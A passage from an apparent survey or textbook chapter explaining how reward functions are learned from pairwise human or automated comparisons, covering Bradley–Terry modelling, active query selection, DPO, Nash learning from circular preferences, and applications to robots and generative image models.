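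The convention can change a robot's behaviour. Suppose judges see only ten-second clips, and two rewards for the delivery robot differ only in that one subtracts 1 point per second and the other adds 1 point per second. Their totals differ by 20 points on every clip, so they predict identical answers. But if a run ends when the robot hands over the parcel, the first reward makes the robot hurry and the second makes it delay. Comparisons between complete runs of different lengths can show which reward fits the judges' preferences, and training on runs of fixed length can keep the difference from affecting behaviour.

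In language models, the offset can differ for every prompt (the text that the model responds to). Judges normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the scores of all answers about goldfish and subtracting 3 from those of all answers about tax doesn't change the difference between any two answers they compare. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that these offsets don't change the best policy in the standard training set-up either. But because of them, a developer can't use the raw scores to tell whether a chatbot is better at poems than at tax advice.

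Judges could instead compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues found no inherent advantage in keeping the prompt the same, and argue that mixing prompts can make the data more useful. But these comparisons are harder to make, because the judge needs a standard that covers both answers to decide, for example, whether a poem is better as a poem than a tax answer is as a tax answer.

### Counting the answers

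Ranking a thousand runs doesn't require asking about all 499,500 pairs. There are $1000!$ possible rankings, and

$$\log_2(1000!) \approx 8{,}530,$$

so identifying one of them takes about 8,530 bits. At one bit per answer at most, no method can manage with fewer than about 8,530 answers on average if all rankings are equally likely beforehand. Merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, needs at most 8,977 if the judge never makes a mistake. At ten seconds an answer, the minimum is already almost 24 hours of judging, and real judges do make mistakes.

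Some projects can collect many comparisons for each item. Sun and colleagues cite a public website that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per chatbot on average. Reward models for chatbots are trained with far fewer comparisons per item. Each answer typically appears in only one, so $N$ answers come with $N/2$ comparisons. The comparison graph is then a collection of isolated pairs, and if every answer had a separate value, we could learn almost nothing from the data about how answers from different pairs compare.

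### Sharing information through features

The assumption that similar items have similar values connects the isolated pairs. If a run's value is a weighted sum of its features, only the weights are unknown, and there may be three weights instead of a thousand values. A preference for the careful run over the hasty one then constrains the penalty for a bump in every run, including runs the robot has not made yet. Fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two runs in each pair, a method that Sun and colleagues trace to 1973.

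Language models replace hand-picked features with an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from the prompt and the answer. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained on such embeddings can predict preferences with an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding and that training comes close to the best fit. The guarantee also covers only the average error on items like those in the training data, so it does not apply when a policy learns to produce something unlike them.

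### Choosing the next question

A program can also learn from fewer answers by choosing which pairs of clips to ask about. Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally plausible. For one pair of clips, the first candidate gives clip 1 a 95 per cent chance of being preferred, and the second gives it 5 per cent. The judge's answer will almost settle which candidate is right. For another pair, both candidates predict an even split, so the answer won't help decide between them.

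*Information gain* captures the difference:

$$I = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits about the judge's answer $y$. The first term is the uncertainty before anyone knows which candidate is right, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if that were known. Both pairs in the example start with 1 bit of uncertainty. For the first pair, 0.29 bits would remain, so the answer is expected to give 0.71 bits of information. For the second, the whole bit would remain, so the answer is expected to give none. As Bıyık and colleagues observe, the rule therefore favours questions that the program can't answer but the person easily can.

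The calculation requires many plausible reward functions, which take a lot of computation to obtain when each is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, a method that obtains them without training a separate network for each. It lets the network's parameters vary along only 200 directions and keeps a normal distribution over the 200 coordinates. After each answer, it updates this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Each random draw from the distribution then gives a plausible reward function.

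Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. For each task, they used 60 questions about clips of 50 steps. On average across tasks, the method predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four other methods and was about five times as fast as training several networks. Policies trained on rewards learned by any of the methods did as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse.

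Choosing questions cleverly doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. Of the three selection rules that Zhou and Biyik tried, only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five methods. Their main experiments used simulated judges whose answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With answers from crowds of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the people, which a single bell-shaped distribution over reward functions can't represent. The method also needed a small initial set of labelled pairs to find its 200 directions, although random directions often worked as well.

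### Reducing the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning

Comparisons carry less information than rewards, so learning from them might be fundamentally harder. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that under certain assumptions it isn't. They place an interface between the judge and an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions and works as follows:

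1. The algorithm tries a run $\tau$ and requests its reward.
2. If the remaining candidates nearly agree on how much better $\tau$ is than a fixed reference run, the interface returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, it has judges compare $\tau$ with the reference run many times and converts the share of wins into a difference in value.
4. It discards candidates that fit the accumulated results badly.

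The algorithm then needs no more runs than it would with the true reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most proportional to

$$\frac{D^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

where $D$ measures how varied the candidate reward functions are, $g$ is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in value into win rates. A robot may practise for a million runs without needing a million answers, because the interface stops asking once the candidates agree.

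The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. It also assumes that the curve is known and that its slope never falls to zero, which is essential. Suppose a judge never errs and always prefers the best outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to the worst. One policy always produces the middling outcome, and another produces the best or the worst with equal probability. The better policy depends on whether the middling outcome is closer in value to the best or to the worst, but this judge's answers are the same either way. Occasional inconsistencies in a judge's answers make it possible to infer these distances, as they did for Thurstone, but only if the curve is known.

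The number of comparisons can also be very large. For the Bradley–Terry model, the slope is 0.25 between equal runs but only about 0.0066 between runs whose rewards differ by 5 units. The bound depends on the square of $\alpha$, so allowing gaps of that size multiplies the bound by about 1,400. The interface also relies on independent answers to the same question, but a person who sees the same two runs again may remember the earlier answer. The result shows that comparisons pose no new obstacle in principle when judges are noisy in a known way.

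### Skipping the separate reward model

Language model developers can also train the policy on the comparisons directly. Rafailov and colleagues' method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), starts from the usual objective for the last stage of training. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the developer wants a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

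Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

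The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. It is exactly the kind of offset that comparisons can't determine, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the old model, and the preferred and rejected answers $y_w$ and $y_l$:

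$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the loss makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments where the language model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

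The developer picks $\beta$, which controls how strongly people's preferences change the best policy. Suppose the old model gives two answers equal probability, and people prefer one of them 80 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the preferred answer four times the probability of the other. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is 16, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is about a million.

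In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the usual method of training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning. DPO skips both steps, but the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old model's still defines a reward function, and DPO still depends on the Bradley–Terry model being right.

### Circular preferences

Suppose many more answers confirm that A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time. But when people first compare A and C directly, C wins 60 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 10. No hidden values can reproduce these results, because A's value would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

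The combined preferences of several judges can form a circle even if each judge is consistent. If one person ranks three runs A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single judge's preferences can also be circular, as those of the Llama 3 models sometimes were, and Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 that found the same in people.

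The Bradley–Terry model still produces values for circular data. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives B and C the same value and predicts that A beats each of them 60 per cent of the time. A policy trained on those values will always choose A, although most judges prefer C to A.

An alternative is to drop the values and treat the preferences as a game. Two players each propose an item, and the judge's choice decides who wins. A sensible strategy is one that no opponent can beat more than half the time, which in this example means proposing A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. Against this mixture, A wins exactly half the time, because its wins against B make up for its losses to C. B and C also win exactly half the time. When both players use the mixture, neither can gain by changing strategy, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

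Wang and colleagues call a policy with this property a von Neumann winner. One always exists. When preferences do follow hidden values and the environment involves no chance, it is the best policy. They reduce the search for it to a known kind of two-player learning problem. If judges care only about how a run ends, two copies of a standard algorithm can find an approximate winner by training against each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits them with the first study of this version of the problem.

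*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the idea to language models. Its preference model takes two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, so it can represent circular preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that adding a KL penalty like the one in DPO's objective guarantees that the game has only one equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate images.

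The equilibrium never includes an item if some alternative does better against every opponent. But it depends only on how often people prefer one item to another, not on how strongly. If 60 per cent of people slightly prefer a faster delivery robot and the other 40 per cent are frightened of it, the faster robot wins the game.

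## Comparisons in place of written rewards in robotics

Much of the early work on preferences used a program as the judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hired people to judge instead. Like Akrour and colleagues, they were interested in behaviour that a person can recognise but can't demonstrate.

### Short clips and hidden rewards

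Their system does three things at the same time:

1. A policy acts in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn more of the reward that a neural network predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from these runs, each one to two seconds long. A person prefers one clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward network trains on all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

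The program trains three reward networks and asks people about the pairs on which the networks disagree most. It also assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. The plain Bradley–Terry model gives a wrong answer about two very unequal clips almost no probability, so a single mistake could distort the reward badly. With the 10 per cent assumption, a wrong answer always has a probability of at least 5 per cent.

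To measure how well this works, the researchers took tasks that came with a reward, hid it from the learner, and used it only to grade the learned policies. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. The judges were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, though one of the researchers judged two of the tasks. Each result from human comparisons comes from a single training run.

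The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these answers, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one, possibly because it also favours behaviour that usually comes just before something good, much as shaping does. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

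These tasks normally include a penalty for large forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because nobody can see such forces in a clip. Someone watching the itch-scratching robot also couldn't see how hard it presses on the patient's arm.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, although people made 5,500 comparisons for each game. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, an untrained policy hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely scores. People preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score.

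The researchers then tried behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, describes this as 900 bits of feedback. Another robot learned to run forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the judges understood the method well. Watching the robots was the only way to assess the results.

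People have to keep making comparisons while the policy trains. When they made them all at the start, the reward network learned only about clumsy early behaviour, and the policy soon did things that none of them had seen. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

The researchers also trained a reward network on the exact total reward of each clip, which is more informative than knowing which of two totals is larger. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than training on comparisons. They suggest that the totals varied so widely in size that the network had trouble predicting them. Comparisons can therefore make the reward easier for a network to fit, in addition to being easier for people to judge. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

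### Weights from people, features from engineers

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons to learn how people want a car to drive. Their program generates the two drives that a person compares, looking for a pair where either answer would rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible. In a driving simulation, this method found the intended reward faster than methods that didn't choose which pairs to show.

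The reward was a weighted sum of features that the researchers had written by hand. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used four such features in the same driving simulation: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road, and avoiding the other car. The last of these is

$$-\exp\!\big[-(7\,\Delta x^2 + 3\,\Delta y^2)\big],$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between the two cars across and along the road. It equals −1 when they are in the same place. Lane centres are 0.17 units apart, so when the cars are side by side in neighbouring lanes, the feature is $-\exp(-7 \times 0.17^2) \approx -0.82$. By this measure, driving next to another car is 82 per cent as bad as being on top of it.

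Comparisons can raise or lower the weight on this feature, but they can't change its shape. No weight can express the preferences of a driver who doesn't mind having a car alongside but would do almost anything to avoid a crash. Choosing the features is therefore a form of global specification, and the judge decides only how much each feature counts relative to the others.

To measure how much the four written features missed, Katz and colleagues added a fifth that a neural network learned from each person's answers. Fifteen licensed drivers each made 100 comparisons for training and 75 for testing. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of them, by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the driver whose answers the four written features already predicted best. The network still depended on the measurements that the researchers gave it, initially the car's position across the road, heading,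 speed and distance from the other car. It would need other measurements to account for a passenger's concern about sudden braking.

### One reward model for many robots

Newer systems learn from video, so nobody has to write the features. A common approach is to train a model to estimate how much of a task the robot has completed. If a successful demonstration lasts ten seconds, the label is 0.5 after five seconds and 1 at the end. But this rule doesn't work for failed attempts. A robot that drops a cup in the last second hasn't completed 100 per cent of the task, and someone would have to decide how much it had completed at each earlier moment. Researchers have therefore thrown away much of their data on failed attempts.

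Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use comparisons to bring the failures back in. It's hard to say what a failed run deserves at each moment but easy to say that a successful run is better. Their dataset has more than a million runs from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. They built the comparisons automatically, using three rules:

- If two runs attempt the same task, the one that succeeds or gets further is better.
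- If two runs carry out different tasks, the one that matches the instruction is better.
- A stretch of a successful run is better than the same stretch with part of it played backwards.

The model, which has about 4 billion parameters, trains on the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ penalises wrong predictions of which run is better, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$ penalises wrong estimates of progress, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$ penalises wrong judgements of whether the robot has finished. When a robot later learns from the model, its reward is the estimated progress. The comparisons affect this estimate indirectly, because the same network predicts both progress and which run is better. Both runs have eight frames, so the model can't use length to predict which is better.

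The researchers tested the model on 976 new runs from three institutions, some with robots that weren't in the training data. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well its final rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at a task.

| Training | Kendall's $\tau$ | Average reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.54 | 0.24 |
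| Progress and comparisons, with failed runs | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Most of the gain came from adding comparisons, even before real failures were added to the training data. RoboReward, an earlier model that rates runs from 1 to 5, reached 0.50. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so part of its lead comes from its own larger dataset.

The improvement carried over to real robots. On a simple task, at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards raised a robot arm's success rate from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer but didn't improve with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. Each figure is based on only 20 trials, but these gaps are large.

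No person compared any runs for Robometer. The three rules are themselves a written criterion that applies to every task, so engineers don't have to write a new reward for each one. But it measures only task completion. If one robot sets a plate down gently and another bangs it onto the table, both runs count as complete successes.

### Saying in what respect a run is better

People care about how a robot does a task as well as whether it succeeds, which can make it hard to say which of two runs is better overall. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose task is to put toast on a plate. In one run it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. To choose between the runs, a person must decide how much hygiene matters compared with success.

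In this method, a judge compares each pair of runs several times. Each time, the judge names a quality on which the runs differ, such as speed, hygiene or damage to the toast, and says which run is better on that quality. A reward model takes the name of a quality and a video of a run, and outputs a score for that quality alone. The robot's policy trains on all the recorded runs, good and bad, with these scores included in its instructions. To get good behaviour, the user specifies high scores in the instructions.

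Torne and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm and compared it with two main alternatives. The first used the same training method but asked only which run was better overall, with extra pairs because each pair gave only one answer. For the shorts, matching the number of answers would have been impractical, so the researchers collected 1,336 overall judgements, which still took longer than judging each quality separately. The second trained the robot to imitate the original demonstrations and its own successful runs.

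| Task | Pairs compared by quality | Success, comparing by quality | Success, comparing overall | Success, imitating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 295 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% | 29% |

The cube task favours the new method, because the other policies could not be told which of the three bowls to use. Excluding that task, the new method's average success rate is still 73 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for either alternative.

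It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the form of the question. In a simulated task, putting two objects into boxes in the right order, the training method mattered far more. Comparing by quality led to 84 per cent success and comparing overall to 79 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers kept the comparisons by quality but averaged the scores into a single number and trained the policy in a more conventional way, success fell to 18 per cent.

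Judges also had less freedom than the method's name suggests, because the researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance for three of the four real tasks. Judges named their own qualities only in the toast task, where they used 41 different labels. They could add a quality when a clip brought it to mind, so their labels are useful evidence of how hard it is to list everything that matters. As the policy for the shorts task improved, judges shifted their attention from whether the robot made each fold to wrinkles and alignment.

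The trade-off between hygiene and dropped toast remains. Whoever uses the robot now settles it, instead of the judge, by choosing a target score for each quality. Some combinations of scores may be impossible to achieve, but the user can change the targets without training the robot again.

### Comparing runs that never happened

All of these methods need runs to compare, but some runs are too dangerous to produce, such as one that gives a diabetic patient the wrong dose of insulin. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) propose comparing imagined runs instead. Their method, EARS, works in two stages.

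In the first stage, two copies of a language model discuss the task, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They choose a few features that the system can measure, write code to compute each one, and guess the range of each feature's total over a run. For setting pandemic restrictions, the features might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules, and hospital capacity.

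In the second stage, the program creates imagined runs, each a list of numbers made by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range. It shows the judge pairs that differ in at most two features, chosen so that the reward functions that are still plausible rank them differently. For example, one pair might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. As with the two deliveries that differed only in time and closeness, the other features cancel, so the judge weighs one feature against another. The answers determine the weights in a linear reward function.

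The researchers tested EARS on simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two hidden reward functions for each. They used Kendall's $\tau$ again, this time to measure how similarly the learned and hidden rewards ranked 500 simulated runs. The baseline was a language model that wrote a reward function directly.

In the most practical test, another language model made the comparisons, and both it and the baseline worked from the same description of the goals. For the insulin reward that put health first, the written reward scored 0.27 and EARS scored 0.85. For the one that put cost first, they scored 0.79 and 0.89. Even when the description spelled out the hidden health reward in detail, the written reward scored only 0.21, while EARS scored 0.84. As in Hungry Thirsty, turning goals into weights seems to have been the hard part.

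But EARS didn't always help. For one of the traffic rewards, EARS and the baseline both scored about 0.2 with the detailed description, and EARS did worse with the ordinary one. Each result is an average of only three repetitions.

The researchers also had a program make the comparisons according to the hidden reward, giving either 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones. EARS again usually beat the written rewards, and it needed no more answers than methods that compared real runs. This test is somewhat generous, because the researchers had fitted the answering program to the same 500 runs later used for grading. The results also depended heavily on the features, and were substantially worse when the program drew imagined values for the raw measurements instead.

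No one has yet judged these imagined runs. Some are physically impossible, such as one that combines a strict lockdown with the highest infection rate in the range. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about such runs. A list of totals also omits anything the features don't measure, which someone watching a video might notice.

### Using comparisons to check a written reward

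Comparisons can also help someone who wants to keep a written reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward function agrees with a person's comparisons:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward rates as equal, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person rates as equal. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that allows for ties, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

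The delivery robot's original reward gave 60 points to the careful run, 50 to the hasty run, and 75 to the dash between two people. Suppose a person ranks the careful run first, the hasty run second and the dash last. The reward puts one pair in the same order as the person and two pairs in the opposite order, so the coefficient is $(1-2)/3 \approx -0.33$. If the designer subtracts 30 points for passing close to people, the dash falls to 45 and the coefficient rises to 1. The designer can check this immediately, without training a robot.

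Any penalty above 25 points would also give a coefficient of 1, because the coefficient covers only the runs that someone has ranked.

The ranking can include gambles as well as single runs. In the paper's example, a car's reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10 per cent risk of crashing has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it ranks above parking. Someone who would rather park orders one of the six pairs differently, which gives a coefficient of $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. That answer also implies that the crash penalty should be more than 90, since only then does parking have the higher expected return. Comparisons with gambles can therefore help supply the figure for acceptable risk that the audit of driving rewards needed.

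Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states and continue indefinitely. Designers can therefore add this kind of shaping without making a good reward look worse.

### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in Hungry Thirsty with 11 people who worked on or had studied reinforcement learning. The participants saw a ranking of 12 runs and chose between two reward functions at a time. Without the coefficient, they picked the function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw each function's coefficient, they picked the better one 93 per cent of the time, and their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 out of 7.

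Choosing between two rewards is easier than writing one, so in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of clips. Participants watched 15 of them. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw each clip's new return, so they could check whether their reward agreed with the expert about each pair. Six participants also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

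With the coefficient, participants' rewards trained agents that landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent without it. Participants who had the coefficient also rated the workload 30 per cent lower. The success rates are rough because the groups were small. In the group of five without the coefficient, the standard error was also 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. Still, a single summary number seems to have helped people who could already see every return.

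The researchers then used the expert's 148 comparisons to learn the eight weights. The agents landed on the pad 50 per cent of the time with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and 70 per cent with a new loss based on the coefficient, though this difference could be due to chance. The learned weights did about as well as the weights participants had set with the coefficient's help, and significantly better than those set without it. The reward that came with the simulation led to success every time, so better weights existed than those learned from the comparisons or set by most participants.

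An answer that strongly contradicts the current reward, and so looks like a mistake, keeps changing the weights under the Bradley–Terry loss but has almost no effect under the new loss. The difference mattered in the racing game Gran Turismo, where the researchers kept most of a written reward and learned only the weight on progress along the track. They used 1,429 comparisons in which the faster lap always won. The new loss set the weight at 7.0 and the Bradley–Terry loss set it at 0.5, compared with 1.0 in the written reward. Laps averaged about 271 seconds with the new loss and 278 with the Bradley–Terry loss, which was slightly slower than the 276 seconds from the written reward it was meant to improve.

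On two of the simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues also used, learned rewards did much worse than they had in 2017. For one of these, a hopping robot, policies trained on the new loss had an average return of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for those trained on the true reward. The researchers had thousands of comparisons from each judge, far more than the 700 used in 2017. But they had derived them from ratings in an existing dataset, so no judge saw what the policy was doing as it learned. This may explain part of the gap, since it also caused the failures in Pong.

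### Labelling effort and writing effort

The Lunar Lander study comes closest to measuring both kinds of work on the same task. Participants changed the weights 50 times on average without the coefficient and 44 times with it, while the expert made 148 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 148 would take 7 to 12 minutes at that pace. Whole landings take longer to watch than two-second clips, but even at a minute per pair, the expert would have finished in about two and a half hours. Several participants could share those comparisons, or a program could learn the weights from them without any tuning.

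In the Hungry Thirsty study, participants who saw the coefficient needed about half as much time to choose a reward, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers point out that the figure excludes the time needed to rank the runs. They had produced the ranking from the task metric, but a designer without such a metric would have to spend time ranking the runs as well.

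The time an answer takes also depends on what the judge is asked. Torne and colleagues found that an overall judgement took about 1.85 times as long as each judgement about a single quality, because people could answer several questions about single qualities from one viewing of the two videos. For the toast, people gave about five answers per pair. If the same ratio applied there, each pair took $5/1.85 \approx 2.7$ times as long as it would have with one overall question.

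Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They concluded there was little to gain from asking for fewer comparisons. But a real robot can't produce thousands of clips as easily as a simulator, and the clips have to differ in useful ways. To get enough variety for Lunar Lander, the researchers trained agents with several reward functions, so someone had to write those functions before the expert could compare any clips.

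## Text, images and other generated data

A generative model produces text, images or other data, so it can supply thousands of varied items to compare without anyone first writing a reward function. Its basic training doesn't use a reward; the model learns to imitate a collection of examples. But imitation also has a specification problem, because the model learns to reproduce the whole collection when the user may want only part of it, or something better than anything in it.

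Suppose someone has 30,000 photographs of faces and wants a model that generates only old ones. One approach is to select the old faces and train only on those. In general, this means giving every item $x$ a score $f(x)$ and keeping those above a threshold $T$. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Differential-Critic GAN* that a suitable $f$ may not exist, that the result depends heavily on $T$, and that someone has to label the entire dataset. The selection rule is a global criterion, like a written reward for a robot. Selection also discards data, so if only a fifth of the faces are old, the model has to learn what faces look like from a fifth of the photographs.

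### Teaching a critic what the user prefers

Yao and colleagues use comparisons instead, which can come from just part of the dataset. Their method, DiCGAN, is based on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image, and the critic $D$ gives each image a value. The critic learns to make the difference

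$$\mathbb{E}[D(x_{\text{real}})] - \mathbb{E}[D(G(z))]$$

as large as possible, so it gives real images higher values than generated ones. A limit on how steeply the values can change between similar images keeps the difference finite. The generator learns to produce images with high values, and over time its images come to resemble the real ones, young and old alike.

DiCGAN adds a penalty to the critic's training for each pair in which the user prefers $x_w$ to $x_l$:

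$$h = \max\big(0,\; m - [D(x_w) - D(x_l)]\big).$$

The margin $m$ is 1 in the experiments. If the critic gives an old face 0.9 and a young face 0.4, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty disappears once the old face's value is at least 1 higher. The critic now gives higher values to realistic images than to unrealistic ones, and to old faces than to young ones, so the generator can raise the values of its images by making realistic old faces. The young faces still help, because they show what faces look like and which direction to move away from.

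But the original part of the critic's training still pulls the generator towards the whole dataset. If the user wants only a small part of it, the penalty can shift the results only slightly. Yao and colleagues therefore train in rounds. After each round, newly generated images replace the oldest images in the training set, so the set gradually shifts towards what the user wants. In a test with handwritten digits, without this replacement, the penalty produced only slightly more of the desired digit. However, each round needs new comparisons that include generated images.

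### Digits, faces and genes

In these experiments, existing labels or classifiers, rather than people, supplied the preferences, so the researchers could control how much information each method received.

The first dataset contained 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and the goal was to generate only zeros. In each pair, the image with the smaller digit was preferred. Feedback GAN, the main method compared with DiCGAN, also replaces training images with generated ones, but it uses a selector to keep only those that are good enough. With plenty of labels, both methods generated only zeros. When each was limited to 5,000 classifier queries, DiCGAN still generated 99.7 per cent zeros, while Feedback GAN generated 10.3 per cent, about the same share as in the original dataset.

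Yao and colleagues also report that DiCGAN used about 95,000 pairs and Feedback GAN 202 million. The second figure is the number of all pairs of one selected and one rejected image, so it greatly overstates how much labelling the selection required. A GAN trained on only the 4,950 real zeros generated 97.3 per cent zeros, so simple selection worked well here.

Faces were harder. The table shows the share of generated faces that a classifier labeled old and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better).

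| Method | Old faces | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 22.1% | – |
| Training only on old faces | 76.0% | 115.4 |
| Training on all faces, with age labels | 8.3% | 79.7 |
| Adjusting a trained GAN with an age classifier | 99.7% | 107.1 |
| Feedback GAN | 24.7% | 51.6 |
| DiCGAN | 33.4% | 49.7 |
| DiCGAN with a more advanced network | 57.0% | 36.5 |

The two methods that generated the most old faces also produced very blurry images. DiCGAN's images were clearer, but two thirds of its faces weren't old when it used the same network as the other methods. The result in the last row, with the advanced network, is encouraging, but none of the other methods were tested with that network.

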